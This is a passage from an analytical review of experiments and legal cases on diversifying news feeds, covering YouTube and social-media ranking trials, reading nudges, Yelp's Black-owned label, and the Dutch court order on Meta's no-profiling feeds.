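| Banner | 8.9% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Control | 8.3% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

The experiment directly compares a suggestion, the banner, with a changed default. Only 12.7 percent of the people who saw the banner clicked its button, and the banner group watched no more news than the control group. Persuading participants that news matters could not have achieved much, since they already rated its importance at about 4 out of 5 before the trial.

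People whose extension played videos in the background watched about one more news video per active day than the control group, up from an average of roughly 0.4 in the first week. In the fourth week, after the extension stopped playing videos, news still made up 19 percent of their recommendations, but its share of what they watched fell to 8.7 percent. They still watched 0.25 more news videos a day than the control group.

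Yu and colleagues suggest that viewing fell because the fourth week coincided with Christmas or New Year for most participants. Another possible explanation is that the count included a few background videos, which would make news viewing look too high during the treatment and drop as soon as it ended. The researchers seem to have excluded most of them, because a browser left open for three hours would play 18 background videos and the recorded increase was only one a day. The fourth-week figures do not have this problem, so they are the safest evidence that people chose to watch more news.

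The background videos stayed in a viewing history that YouTube continued to use for recommendations, whereas Spotify's podcast lists were fixed. This may explain why the effect outlasted the treatment. One week is too short to show how long the effect would last.

### Political balance and opinions

Yu and colleagues measured each video's political slant by looking at who shared it on Twitter and which political accounts those people followed. Negative scores are left-leaning and positive scores right-leaning. Between the first and fourth weeks, the average slant of recommended news and political videos went from 0.35 to 0.24 for very conservative users and from −0.13 to −0.02 for very liberal users.

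People's viewing also became more balanced, most clearly among conservatives, whose average slant fell from 0.56 to 0.30. But someone who watches ten videos with a slant of 0.6 and then adds ten neutral ones will also average 0.3, without giving up any of the original ten or seeing anything from the left. The fourth-week averages also include fewer people, because some had stopped taking part.

In almost every group, people picked videos closer to their own politics than the ones YouTube recommended. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) also found that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating influence. The trial suggests that a recommender can still affect how much news people watch, even if they choose news close to their own politics.

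The extra news had no measurable effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, polarization or support for democratic norms. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the analysis related people's answers to how much news they had watched, adjusting for which group they were in, and so lost much of the benefit of random assignment. The trial also lasted only two weeks, and with about 400 people per group it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Levy found. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a purpose-built video site that gave people balanced or slanted recommendations.

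Yu and colleagues found that people with background videos were active on YouTube for about half a day more than the control group over the two weeks. But the analysis covers only the 1,188 people who watched at least seven videos in the first three weeks, including at least one during the treatment. It would leave out anyone who gave up YouTube when the news arrived, although the groups did not differ significantly in how many people the researchers excluded for inactivity.

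### Rewriting feeds on their way to the screen

A team led by Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, tested a more direct method on Facebook, X and Reddit. The team held a contest for ranking algorithms that might benefit society. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the call for entries, listed $60,000 in prizes and an expected cost of about $50,000 to test each algorithm. The team tested three entries and two algorithms of its own from September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the presidential election, and published the results in 2026.

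Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, the extension caught the first 50 or so posts before they appeared on the page and sent their text to the team's server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts, and the extension displayed the new list. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. The server waited half a second before replying for every participant, including those in the control group, so that a slower feed could not explain any difference between groups.

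Unlike the YouTube extension, which had to influence an algorithm's recommendations, this one could guarantee that a post appeared, as long as the participant was using a computer with the extension running.

### Three kinds of variety

The first contest entry, Add News, inserted posts from 95 news outlets that both Ad Fontes and NewsGuard, another rating company, considered highly reliable. It drew a quarter of the posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The added posts made up at most 15 percent of a person's daily posts, and Add News did not remove any others from the feed.

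To match news to a person's interests, the software took 50 posts from their recent feeds and found the five most similar news posts for each. A news post scored one point for each list it appeared on, and the software added the 50 highest-scoring posts to the queue in random order. If a feed were mostly about baseball and mortgages, for example, a report on interest rates might be among the closest matches for 12 of the sampled posts and score 12 points, while a report on a Senate vote might match only one and score 1. This method adds news that stays close to familiar subjects, but it does not preserve the political balance of the pool, so one person's matches could come mainly from one side.

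The second entry, Diverse Approval, replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones likely to appeal to both parties. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and to an average Democrat. A post needed at least a 3 for each to qualify, so one with scores of 5 and 2 did not. The software ranked qualifying posts by the lower of their two scores. If posts about politics and social issues made up less than 15 percent of the feed, it added more.

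This adds common ground to a feed but can make it less varied in one respect, because it removes one-sided arguments that a deliberative recommender would set against each other.

The third entry, Challenging Stereotypes, replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradicted common ideas about the parties. Examples given to the language model included a well-known liberal who is skeptical about immigration and the news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. The software also used each user's answers to a survey on nine political topics to find posts they would probably disagree with from a source they would usually agree with, or the reverse. This comes closest to adding differently situated speakers, although the software classified speakers by their politics rather than their life experience.

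The team's own two algorithms changed the tone of the feed by reordering posts and comments, without adding or removing any. One moved up those that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other did the same and also moved down insults, threats and expressions of moral outrage.

### A small fall in hostility

The researchers compared changes in each group's answers over time with changes in the control group's. Across all five algorithms, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. The index combined how warmly people felt toward each party's supporters with how comfortable they would be being friends with them.

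The gap between the parties on the 100-point warmth scale narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. By itself, this change fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long term, so the team concludes that the change would undo two and a half years of polarization. The change in the index would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 49th percentile.

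People appeared to feel slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. If both changes are real, roughly half of the drop in polarization came from people liking their own party less.

The supplement gives results for each algorithm. In the table, a negative number for polarization means less hostility, use is measured in minutes per day, and a dagger marks differences significant at the 5 percent level.

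| Algorithm | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook use | X use | Reddit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Constructive posts up, hostile posts down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |

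Add News was the only one of the three contest entries with a significant effect of its own on polarization. Its lead over the others could be due to chance, since the experiment was too small to tell the five apart. A strict correction for five tests would also require a *p*-value below 0.01, which neither of the two significant results reached.

Diverse Approval may have had little effect because its scores were a model's estimates, which the team did not systematically check against real readers. In another experiment, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, a similar algorithm prioritized posts that won approval across political divides and increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases.

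The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* attributes the contrast with the 2020 Facebook experiment to the different changes made to the feeds. That may be right, but the effect, like Levy's, is small enough to be compatible with the 2020 findings, so no explanation is needed.

X may have contributed most of the effect. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the intervention, the estimated fall in polarization was only 0.015 standard deviations and was not significant.

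### News that did not add knowledge

Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news, although it was meant to. The estimated effect was −0.089 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. In the 2018 homepage experiment, by contrast, people did learn from a little extra news.

The test may have been too crude. Each survey asked about only five headlines, all from leading political stories that people could have heard about anywhere during an election campaign. Add News chose stories to match each person's interests, so someone could have learned a lot about interest rates without scoring higher. People may also have scrolled past the news.

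Participants reported a slightly worse experience, by 0.038 standard deviations across all five algorithms. They were asked whether they had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly or seen content they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. The researchers suggest that news can be depressing and that unfamiliar accounts may have displaced posts people valued. The second explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes better than Add News, which removed nothing. The team also had little chance to test the algorithms with users and improve them before the trial.

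### How much use changed

In the study, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers do not know why X differed. They conclude that a platform's existing algorithm is not always the best, even for its own business.

These pooled figures are doubtful. On every platform, they match the supplement's separate estimates for the two tone-based algorithms to within 0.001 minutes, and the pooled counts of likes, shares and other engagement also match the counts for those two algorithms. Either someone copied the wrong numbers or the statistical model effectively left out the three contest entries. An average of the five separate estimates, weighted by group size, gives a fall of about 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.11 on Reddit, and a rise of about 0.13 on X. The rise on X would be less than half the published figure, and Diverse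 Approval clearly reduced use on X.

Before the trial began, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024) registered its plan in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, naming total time across the three platforms as the main measure of use. The pooled estimate on this measure is a decrease of 0.19 minutes (about 11 seconds) a day, which is not significant at the 5 percent level. This estimate has the same problem as the other pooled figures.

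The separate estimate for Add News is more useful to a service considering adding news. Combined use fell by 0.03 minutes from an average of 8.4 minutes a day, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of about 0.36 minutes to a gain of 0.30. This rules out a large drop in use but does not rule out a loss of 4 percent. Facebook would have more reason to object, since its users spent about 7 percent less time there with Add News.

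### Who stayed in the experiment

More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. Many removed it almost immediately, possibly because they did not understand when they would be paid. The analysis covers the 9,386 who completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week.

This early loss does not make the comparison between groups unfair. Everyone's feed kept its usual ranking for at least the first 14 days, so nobody who left in the first week could have been reacting to a new algorithm. But the results describe only people who used Chrome on a computer, tolerated a slightly slower feed and let researchers record what they saw. About 62 percent of them were Democrats or leaned that way.

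Later dropout could have distorted the results more, because only 53 percent of the people analyzed answered a survey after the changes began. But the response rate was almost the same with and without a new algorithm, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out. Serious distortion is therefore unlikely, although similar numbers of people could still have left each group for different reasons.

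The treatment was also shorter than the study's description of a six-month experiment suggests. Technical delays pushed the start of Add News to October 5 on X and Reddit and to October 21 on Facebook. The first follow-up survey began on October 29, when Facebook users had seen the added news for about a week. The last survey, in mid-January, had fewer respondents. The Add News results therefore reflect one to fourteen weeks of extra news, depending on the platform and the survey.

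### Would a platform get larger effects?

The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone, for three reasons. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Users who became less hostile might share less hostile posts with their friends. Politicians and publishers might change what they write if constructive posts reached more people.

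The argument about phones is the strongest. Participants spent an average of 8 or 9 minutes a day on the three sites with the extension running, while about half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. For those people, the experiment may have changed less than a tenth of what they saw on social media. But changing more of what people see would not necessarily have a proportionally larger effect. In a 2020 experiment, Facebook itself changed how participants' feeds were ranked, and their attitudes did not measurably change.

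The other two reasons depend on how people would respond to a change that no experiment has tested. If publishers learned what the software rewards, some would become more constructive and others would only imitate the style. Users could also move to another service if a worse experience continued for years. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations might grow or disappear under these conditions. Members of the team are now building open feeds for Bluesky and related apps, where people can choose a new algorithm without an extension.

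### Simulated users

Recruiting participants cost the team more than $400,000, which explains the interest in cheaper ways to compare designs. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) replaced people with 13,835 simulated users run by GPT-4o-mini. Each had an age, gender and level of education, and reacted to 20 feeds of 40 real Twitter posts.

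In unchanged feeds, news received 1.1 percent of the simulated users' likes, comments, reposts and follows. Adding two news posts at random places raised this to 7.6 percent, and adding four raised it to 12 percent. Putting two posts in first and third place raised it to 40.8 percent. Showing the two randomly placed posts under a celebrity's name raised it to 15 percent.

To check the simulation, Li and colleagues compared it with the YouTube trial. They divided the rise in news's share of engagement by the rise in its share of the feed:

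16.29 / 11.99 = 1.36 for people on YouTube

6.55 / 4.93 = 1.33 for simulated users with two added posts

The close agreement depends on how one measures the YouTube feed. Li and colleagues calculated the rise of 11.99 points from the trial's public data. The group averages that Yu and colleagues published imply a rise of about 9 points, which would make the first ratio nearly 1.9. The two studies also measured different behavior, videos watched in one and mostly likes and comments in the other.

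The simulation probably overestimates the effect of position. Moving the two posts to first and third place produced seven times as many reactions to news. D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated that each place gained was worth about 11 percent when people chose from a list of ten. At that rate, the same move in a list of 40 would produce between three and four times as many reactions. Simulated users do not scroll, because the model reads all 40 posts as one long text, and in the unchanged feeds 70 percent of its reactions went to the first three. Li and colleagues accept that this may exaggerate the benefit of the top places, and they had no comparable trial with people to check the result against.

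## Prompts and labels that invite people to look further

The YouTube banner about the benefits of news did not lead people to watch more news. A more specific message might do better. Without changing the list of items, a service can tell readers how one-sided their reading has been, tell them what other people read or value, or label a source so that interested users can find it.

### Showing readers the balance of their own reading

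Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013), in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, tested a Chrome extension called Balancer. They thought many people agree in principle with reading a mix of views but don't realize how one-sided their own reading is. The extension put a small figure on a tightrope in the corner of the browser. The more one-sided a user's news reading was that week, the closer the figure came to falling. Users whose reading was heavily one-sided also got links to neutral sites and sites on the other side.

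Balancer classified more than 10,000 news sites and blogs, according to PBS's *When it comes to politics*. Each had a rating from −1 (conservative) to +1 (liberal), which covered the whole site rather than individual articles. Balancer averaged the ratings of all the sites a person visited, counting every visit, and converted the result to a scale from 1 to 11, where 6 was neutral and higher scores were more liberal.

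By November 18, 2012, 990 people had installed the extension and answered its survey. A control group had to wait 28 days before seeing their results. Munson and colleagues compared what people read in the 28 days before and after installation.

Most participants read mainly liberal sites. In this group, the average score fell by 0.28 points with feedback and by 0.15 without it. The difference of 0.13 was statistically significant (*p* = 0.015) but small. The typical reader in the group had a score of 7.30 and made 187 visits to rated sites in four weeks. Twenty more visits to a neutral site would change the score by about the same amount:

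(187 × 7.30 + 20 × 6) / 207 = 7.17

Four more visits to a strongly conservative site such as Fox News would also move the reader a tenth of the way to neutral. Behind this average, most people hardly changed and a few changed a lot. Munson and colleagues could not use personality, politics, age or gender to predict who would respond.

The paper's abstract gives a higher estimate of one to two extra visits a week to opposing sites, or five to ten to centrist ones. The upper figures come from the right-leaning readers, a group of only about 40 people in which the effect was far from significant (*p* = 0.67). Right-leaning readers in the control group moved 0.83 points toward the center with no feedback. People whose reading is unusual in one month often look more typical in the next, and without a control group this shift would have looked like an effect of the widget.

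Similar feedback can show people who they are hearing from. Matias, Szalavitz and Zuckerman (2017), in *FollowBias*, showed Twitter users what percentage of the accounts they followed belonged to women. In a first trial with 61 people, users of the tool were 45 percentage points more likely to raise that percentage within a week. A second trial, with 78 people, found no effect.

### Telling readers what others do

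Balancer combined feedback with a hint about how people ought to read, because users would want to keep the figure from falling. Modre, Neidhardt and Nalis tested feedback and hints separately in *Value-Based Nudging in News Recommender Systems*, an online survey study presented in September 2023. After they removed incomplete and rushed responses, 117 of 222 remained.

For each of three topics, climate, migration and veganism, participants saw four articles from the Austrian weekly *Falter* and picked the one they would like to read in full. Three of the articles were similar in genre, tone and viewpoint, and the other, always shown third, was different. One group saw feedback on their reading habits next to this article, and another saw a message about social norms with a picture of joined hands.

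| Message | People | Choices | Different article chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 114 | 10 (8.8%) |
| Feedback | 48 | 144 | 21 (14.6%) |
| Norm | 31 | 93 | 22 (23.7%) |

The norm message had a significant effect, but the feedback did not. People choosing at random would have picked the different article 25 percent of the time, so the norm message seems to have removed most of the reluctance to choose it without making people prefer it.

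The study is weak evidence that norms work better than feedback. Modre and colleagues compared each message only with no message. Comparing the figures for the two messages directly gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, and even that treats three choices by the same person as if they came from three people. The feedback was also hypothetical, because the researchers had no record of what anyone had read. People only picked articles in a survey, so their choices do not show what they would read on a real news site.

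Norm messages had less support in a larger test. Mattis, Groot Kormelink and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging News Readers*, built a news website and, between October 2022 and January 2023, asked 580 people in the Netherlands to choose and read an article in each of four rounds. Each round included one article on current affairs, alongside sports, finance and entertainment. In three rounds, the current affairs article had a red ribbon with a message that it was the most read, that 85 percent of readers found it important to know about, or that reading it makes you a better-informed citizen.

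The ribbons raised the odds of choosing the article by an estimated 21 to 27 percent, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The 95 percent intervals range from a small decrease to an increase of about 60 percent, so a useful effect is still possible. Position had a clearer effect, as each place further down the list cut the odds by 24 percent.

Many people never noticed the ribbons, and only 13 percent could later pick out the wording of all three. Peacock, Masullo and Stroud (2022), in *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility*, also found that readers pay little attention to labels on news stories. In the Dutch study, the "85 percent" ribbon had a much larger effect among people who remembered it. Mattis and colleagues take this as a sign that labels work only when readers notice them, but people may instead have remembered the label because they had opened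 the article.

The newest evidence is no more encouraging. *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders* (Forstner, Starke and Trattner, 2026) reports two experiments in which 350 Americans chose between an article from their favorite news category and one from their least favorite. Some saw a label on the less appealing article saying that it had been fact-checked, and others saw one saying that 82 percent of readers their age in their region recommended it. No label significantly increased how often people chose that article, which was 22 percent of the time in the first experiment and 29 percent in the second.

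Norm messages have another drawback for unfamiliar sources. An honest service needs real figures to support them, and it cannot call an outlet popular when few people read it. These messages are therefore better suited to a neglected story that most readers would consider important than to a little-known speaker.

### Helping diners find Black-owned restaurants

Labels can also show who owns or produces an item. In June 2020 the review site Yelp began letting people search for Black-owned businesses. In *The Benefits of Revealing Race*, Aneja, Luca and Reshef (2023) used Yelp's records from April 2019 to August 2021 to study the effect on restaurants in seven American metropolitan areas.

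Many owners chose whether to take the label, so it was not randomly assigned. Aneja and colleagues therefore matched labeled restaurants with unlabeled ones that had the same zip code and similar ratings and recent trends, then compared how their business changed. Suppose calls to a labeled restaurant rise from two a week to five, while calls to a similar unlabeled one rise from two to three. The estimated effect of the label is then two extra calls a week. The matched sample had 27,834 restaurants, of which 1,288 eventually got the label.

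| Weekly measure | Increase | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the restaurant's Yelp page | 25 | +67% |
| Visits to its website through Yelp | Almost 4 | More than +100% |
| Calls through Yelp | Almost 2 | More than +100% |
| Orders through Yelp | Almost 1 | +53% |
| Revenue through Yelp | $20 | +52% |
| Visits in person | 3 to 3.5 | +10% to +15% |

The percentages are large partly because restaurants got so little business through Yelp to begin with. The estimate for in-person visits, based on smartphone location data for a smaller set of restaurants, is a better guide to how much the label helped an owner.

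The gains were largest in neighborhoods with fewer Black residents and in counties where most people had voted Democratic in 2016. They were also larger where residents showed less racial bias on a test of how quickly people associate Black and white faces with good or bad words. The number of white reviewers rose by about 37 percent, while the number of Black reviewers did not clearly change. Restaurants with above-average ratings benefited more. Aneja and colleagues found no significant backlash in areas with more bias.

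Yelp introduced the label just after the killing of George Floyd, when many people were looking for ways to support Black-owned businesses. The timing does not seem to explain the whole effect. Restaurants that got the label at least six weeks later also gained, and a label for Latinx-owned businesses, introduced that September, raised page views by about 60 percent. When the furniture site Wayfair labeled its Black suppliers in 2023, visits to their pages rose by about 57 percent, although the effect on revenue was less certain.

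Much of the effect probably came from the search tool rather than the label. About half of the restaurants had claimed the label, which appeared on their Yelp pages. Yelp had classified the rest as Black-owned because they were described that way in at least two reviews. These came up in searches for Black-owned businesses but had no label on their pages, yet they gained at least as much on most measures. Yelp's tool is therefore more like Pinterest's original skin-tone filter than a message urging people to try something new.

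### From restaurants to speakers

Reshef had worried that the label would do harm, since earlier research found that revealing sellers' race on Airbnb and eBay increased discrimination. In WashU's *Research reveals corporate strategy to support Black-owned businesses, avoid backlash* (2025), he suggests that Yelp avoided this because the label mainly reached people who had chosen to look for it, even if many other residents of a city would avoid a Black-owned restaurant.

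People who post on social media usually show everyone who they are. In *Discrimination in the Formation of Academic Networks*, Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna (2023) created fictitious Twitter accounts for economics PhD students, used them to follow real members of the site's economics community, and counted how many people followed each account back. ProMarket reports that accounts presented as white women at prestigious universities were followed back 23.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent for those presented as Black men at less prestigious ones. Accounts presented as Black men at top universities were followed back no more often than those presented as white men at lower-ranked universities.

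Political leaning may not help Black speakers as it seemed to help Black-owned restaurants. *Racial bias in social media connections crosses political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes another large Twitter experiment, in which users were generally less likely to follow Black accounts back, whatever their politics. People may be willing to buy dinner from a Black-owned business but still be less willing to listen to a Black stranger.

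Listening to someone is also harder than eating at their restaurant. A diner can enjoy a meal without learning anything about the owner's life, and Yelp's data do not show whether anyone's views changed. A news outlet's ownership is a poor guide to its content, because the owner seldom writes the articles. The Yelp study is good evidence for offering a search option to people who already want to hear from a particular group, but much weaker evidence for labeling every speaker or outlet for all users.

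### Seeing a story from several sides

Ground News, an app and website, gathers reports on the same event from many outlets and shows how many of those outlets lean left, center or right. Its Blindspot feed lists stories that outlets on one side have covered much more than outlets on the other. Ground News also uses AI to summarize stories and compare how each side covers them. AllSides, an American site, shows reports from the left, center and right side by side.

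Ground News advertises itself as a way to see every side of a story, but independent randomized trials of it are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from NewsCube, a 2009 research system that grouped Korean news articles on a topic by the aspect they covered. In a laboratory experiment, as Munson and colleagues describe it, people using NewsCube read more stories and explored more aspects than people using Google News or a version that grouped articles at random. The comparison with the random version suggests that the sorting itself helped, not just the novelty of the layout. However, people in a laboratory have been asked to read the news, and NewsCube did not sort articles by political leaning.

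These products do have one advantage over Balancer. They show readers a comparison of headlines while they are still deciding what to open, whereas Balancer told people about their reading after they had done it. Munson and colleagues expect the earlier timing to be more effective.

Outlets may ignore a story on a list of blind spots because it embarrasses their side or because it is trivial or wrong, and counting outlets does not reveal the reason. Summaries written by a language model can introduce readers to arguments they would never have looked for, but readers who then feel no need to open the original will not notice changes like those people suspected in the rewritten MSNBC headlines.

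### Who responds and who looks away

The people who install such tools are often already curious. Balancer's users were unpaid and found it through advertisements, news coverage and the researchers' own networks. *Turn and Face the Strange* (McKay, Owyong and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 18 people, 10 of whom had deliberately looked for opposing views without any prompt. One of them, a left-leaning woman, regularly read *The Economist* to follow its arguments for free markets. All 18 had recently changed their minds about something important, so they were probably more open than most people. Even so, one said she would never believe anything in the *Daily Mail* because of its agenda.

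Labels can also help people avoid a source. A liberal who sees an article tagged "conservative" can use the tag to find another view or to skip the article. *To label or not to label* (2018), an experiment with a two-column news feed, found that labels showing an article's stance could make people more likely to choose articles they already agreed with and could increase agreement with fake news. A company that wants to reduce one-sided reading should therefore test whether its labels increase it instead, and count the articles people skip as well as those they open.

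Repetition may weaken a prompt that works at first. Balancer's trial lasted only four weeks, and Forstner and colleagues showed each person just two pairs of articles. In both of their experiments, people chose the less appealing article less often in the second round; in the larger experiment, the share fell from 33 to 24.5 percent. The drops could be due to chance, and the researchers call for longer studies of what happens when readers see such labels every day.

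Some readers also resent the advice. In 13 interviews that followed the Dutch experiment, reactions to the "better-informed citizen" ribbon ranged from "interesting" to "patronizing." One person thought the ribbons looked like advertisements and suspected that someone was trying to get clicks. Others wanted labels tailored to their interests, though one of them found it scary that a label could influence his clicks without his noticing. People may well approve of balanced reading in general and still dislike being told to do it. Munson and colleagues suggest this may be because most people think the other side needs to listen more.

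## A court order on Meta's default feed, and what other feeds do

A service can let people switch to another kind of feed instead of urging them to read differently. European Union law requires the largest platforms to offer such a switch, and Dutch courts have ruled on how well it must work.

The law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to Facebook and Instagram since 2023. Several of its rules concern profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person, such as their interests. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* explains the three articles at issue and how the court applied them.

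| Article | Rule | Finding against Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | Very large platforms must offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system | Facebook had no such option for Reels, its short videos |
| 27(3) | Users must be able to select and change their preferred option directly and easily, on the screen where the content appears | Several screens hid the option, and the apps did not keep the user's choice |
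| 25 | No "dark patterns", designs that mislead users or wear them down | Returning users to the profiled feed caused "choice fatigue" |

### The first ruling

Facebook and Instagram already had chronological feeds, but these were hard to find. Facebook users had to go through a menu, and Instagram users on Android phones had to discover a switch behind the logo. Both services also returned users to the profiled feed when they moved to another section or reopened the app, so users had to select the chronological feed again each time.

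In April 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other European organizations complained to Ireland's media regulator, as Golunova (2025) recounts in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order ahead of the Dutch parliamentary election on October 29.

On October 2, 2025, the court gave Meta's Irish company two weeks to make Dutch users' choice of feed persist when they moved between sections and after they closed the app. Meta also had to make the option without profiling easy to reach on Facebook's home page, in Instagram's Android app and in Reels on both services. In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri quotes the court's reasoning that a user who moves between sections has not deliberately decided to return to profiling.

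The court did not grant everything Bits of Freedom wanted. It refused to make Meta label its screens "Profiled", and it accepted the existing switch on Instagram's iPhone home page.

If Meta did not comply, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Dutch courts use such payments to enforce their orders, not to punish past violations, and a company that obeys in time pays nothing.

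### What Meta disputed on appeal

Meta appealed and asked for until January 31, 2026, to make the changes. It argued that they affected the core of its systems and required security tests and approval by Apple and Google. On October 28, the day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until December 31. The court found that a temporary fix would save little time and carry greater risks. The election had been one reason for the urgency, but Dutch voters still had the old design throughout the campaign.

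Meta told the court that it made the changes on January 6, 2026, though technical problems would delay them until mid-March for about 4 percent of users. According to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026), Dutch users could now keep a chronological feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow.

One working day before the appeal hearing on January 26, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law. Bits of Freedom's *Where do we stand in our legal fight* (2026) calls this a victory because Meta no longer legally disputed the violation. But Meta dropped the dispute only for this appeal, and told the judges that it still disagreed with the finding and would argue the point in full proceedings.

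Meta's remaining arguments were mostly procedural. It said that the case was not urgent, especially after the election, that the two-week deadline had been too short, and that Bits of Freedom had not consulted it properly before suing. On March 10, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order. It held that the case was urgent by its nature, because it aimed to stop a continuing violation and protect users' freedom to gather information. The court no longer needed to rule on the deadline, since the earlier suspension had already implied that it was unrealistic.

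Bits of Freedom also complained that people who chose the unprofiled feed lost essential functions of the apps. The appeal judges did not rule on this complaint because the group had not attached a legal claim to it. The order therefore covers how easily people can find and keep the unprofiled feed, but not how good it has to be. Meta could comply by offering a feed that few people would enjoy using.

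The judges raised the ceiling on the penalty to €10 million because Meta could have reached the old one in 50 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. How much Meta owes, if anything, depends on what counts as late. Counting only five days in January would give €500,000, while counting every day until the last 4 percent of users got the changes would give more than €7 million.

### Where the case stands

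Meta told Reuters that it was confident it complied with the DSA and that it would challenge the order in "full scale" proceedings (Sterling, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*). It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but does not re-examine the facts. Fabbri notes that a win there could bring back the old design.

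By August 26, 2026, Meta seemed to be complying with every order, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). The group was still discussing with Meta whether it had made all the changes on time. Checking compliance had been difficult because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different groups of users different versions of a screen.

The order covers only the Netherlands. The European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against large platforms, has not officially explained what Article 27(3) requires. Other platforms face similar complaints. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argued in March under the same three articles that YouTube makes its option without profiling hard to reach.

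### A choice of feed is not a varied feed

The ruling protects people who have chosen a feed, but it does not make the unprofiled feed the default, so a Dutch user who changes no settings still gets the profiled one. Since people tend to keep defaults, the change may reach only a minority. After the first ruling, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) asked whether users would move to the chronological feed or still prefer the profiled one. The Commission does not seem to know either, because in August 2025 it invited bids for research into how often people use such controls.

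The law also does not require the alternative feed to be varied. Article 38, as quoted in DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, requires "at least one option" without profiling. A feed of the newest posts qualifies even if every account in it belongs to the same political party.

The DSA's rules on risk come closer to addressing variety. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess at least once a year whether their services harm, among other things, the "freedom and pluralism of the media". Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find and lists changing recommender systems as one option. A platform could adopt an inclusive default or choose another measure.

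### What chronological order does to a feed

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows without ranking them by the company's guesses about the person's taste. This could help people who have chosen to follow an outlet from the opposing political side. In Levy's experiment, Facebook gave each such outlet about a third less of the feed than a like-minded one. In a chronological feed, an outlet's share would depend only on how often it posted.

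That rule is also biased, because it favors accounts that post often. Suppose someone follows ten friends who each post once a week and a news outlet that posts 40 times a day. The outlet supplies 280 of the week's 290 posts, even though no algorithm has used data about the user to rank them. The Shannon entropy across the 11 accounts is 0.33 bits, compared with 3.46 if each account supplied an equal share.

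The largest test of chronological feeds took place during the 2020 American election, at the same time as Facebook's experiment with fewer like-minded posts. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to a chronological feed. They report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) that these users then spent substantially less time on both services, which gives the companies a commercial reason to make chronological feeds hard to find. Reducing like-minded posts had hardly changed how long people stayed.

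On Facebook, people also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and less uncivil content. This is a kind of widening, though it doesn't show that people saw more from the other side. On both services, people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook's emergency measures in late 2020 may have exaggerated the difference in untrustworthy content there. Political attitudes did not measurably change.

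### Why switching off the algorithm may come too late

An experiment on X helps explain why attitudes can stay the same. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023.

People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted toward conservative positions, for example on the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly altered affective polarization.

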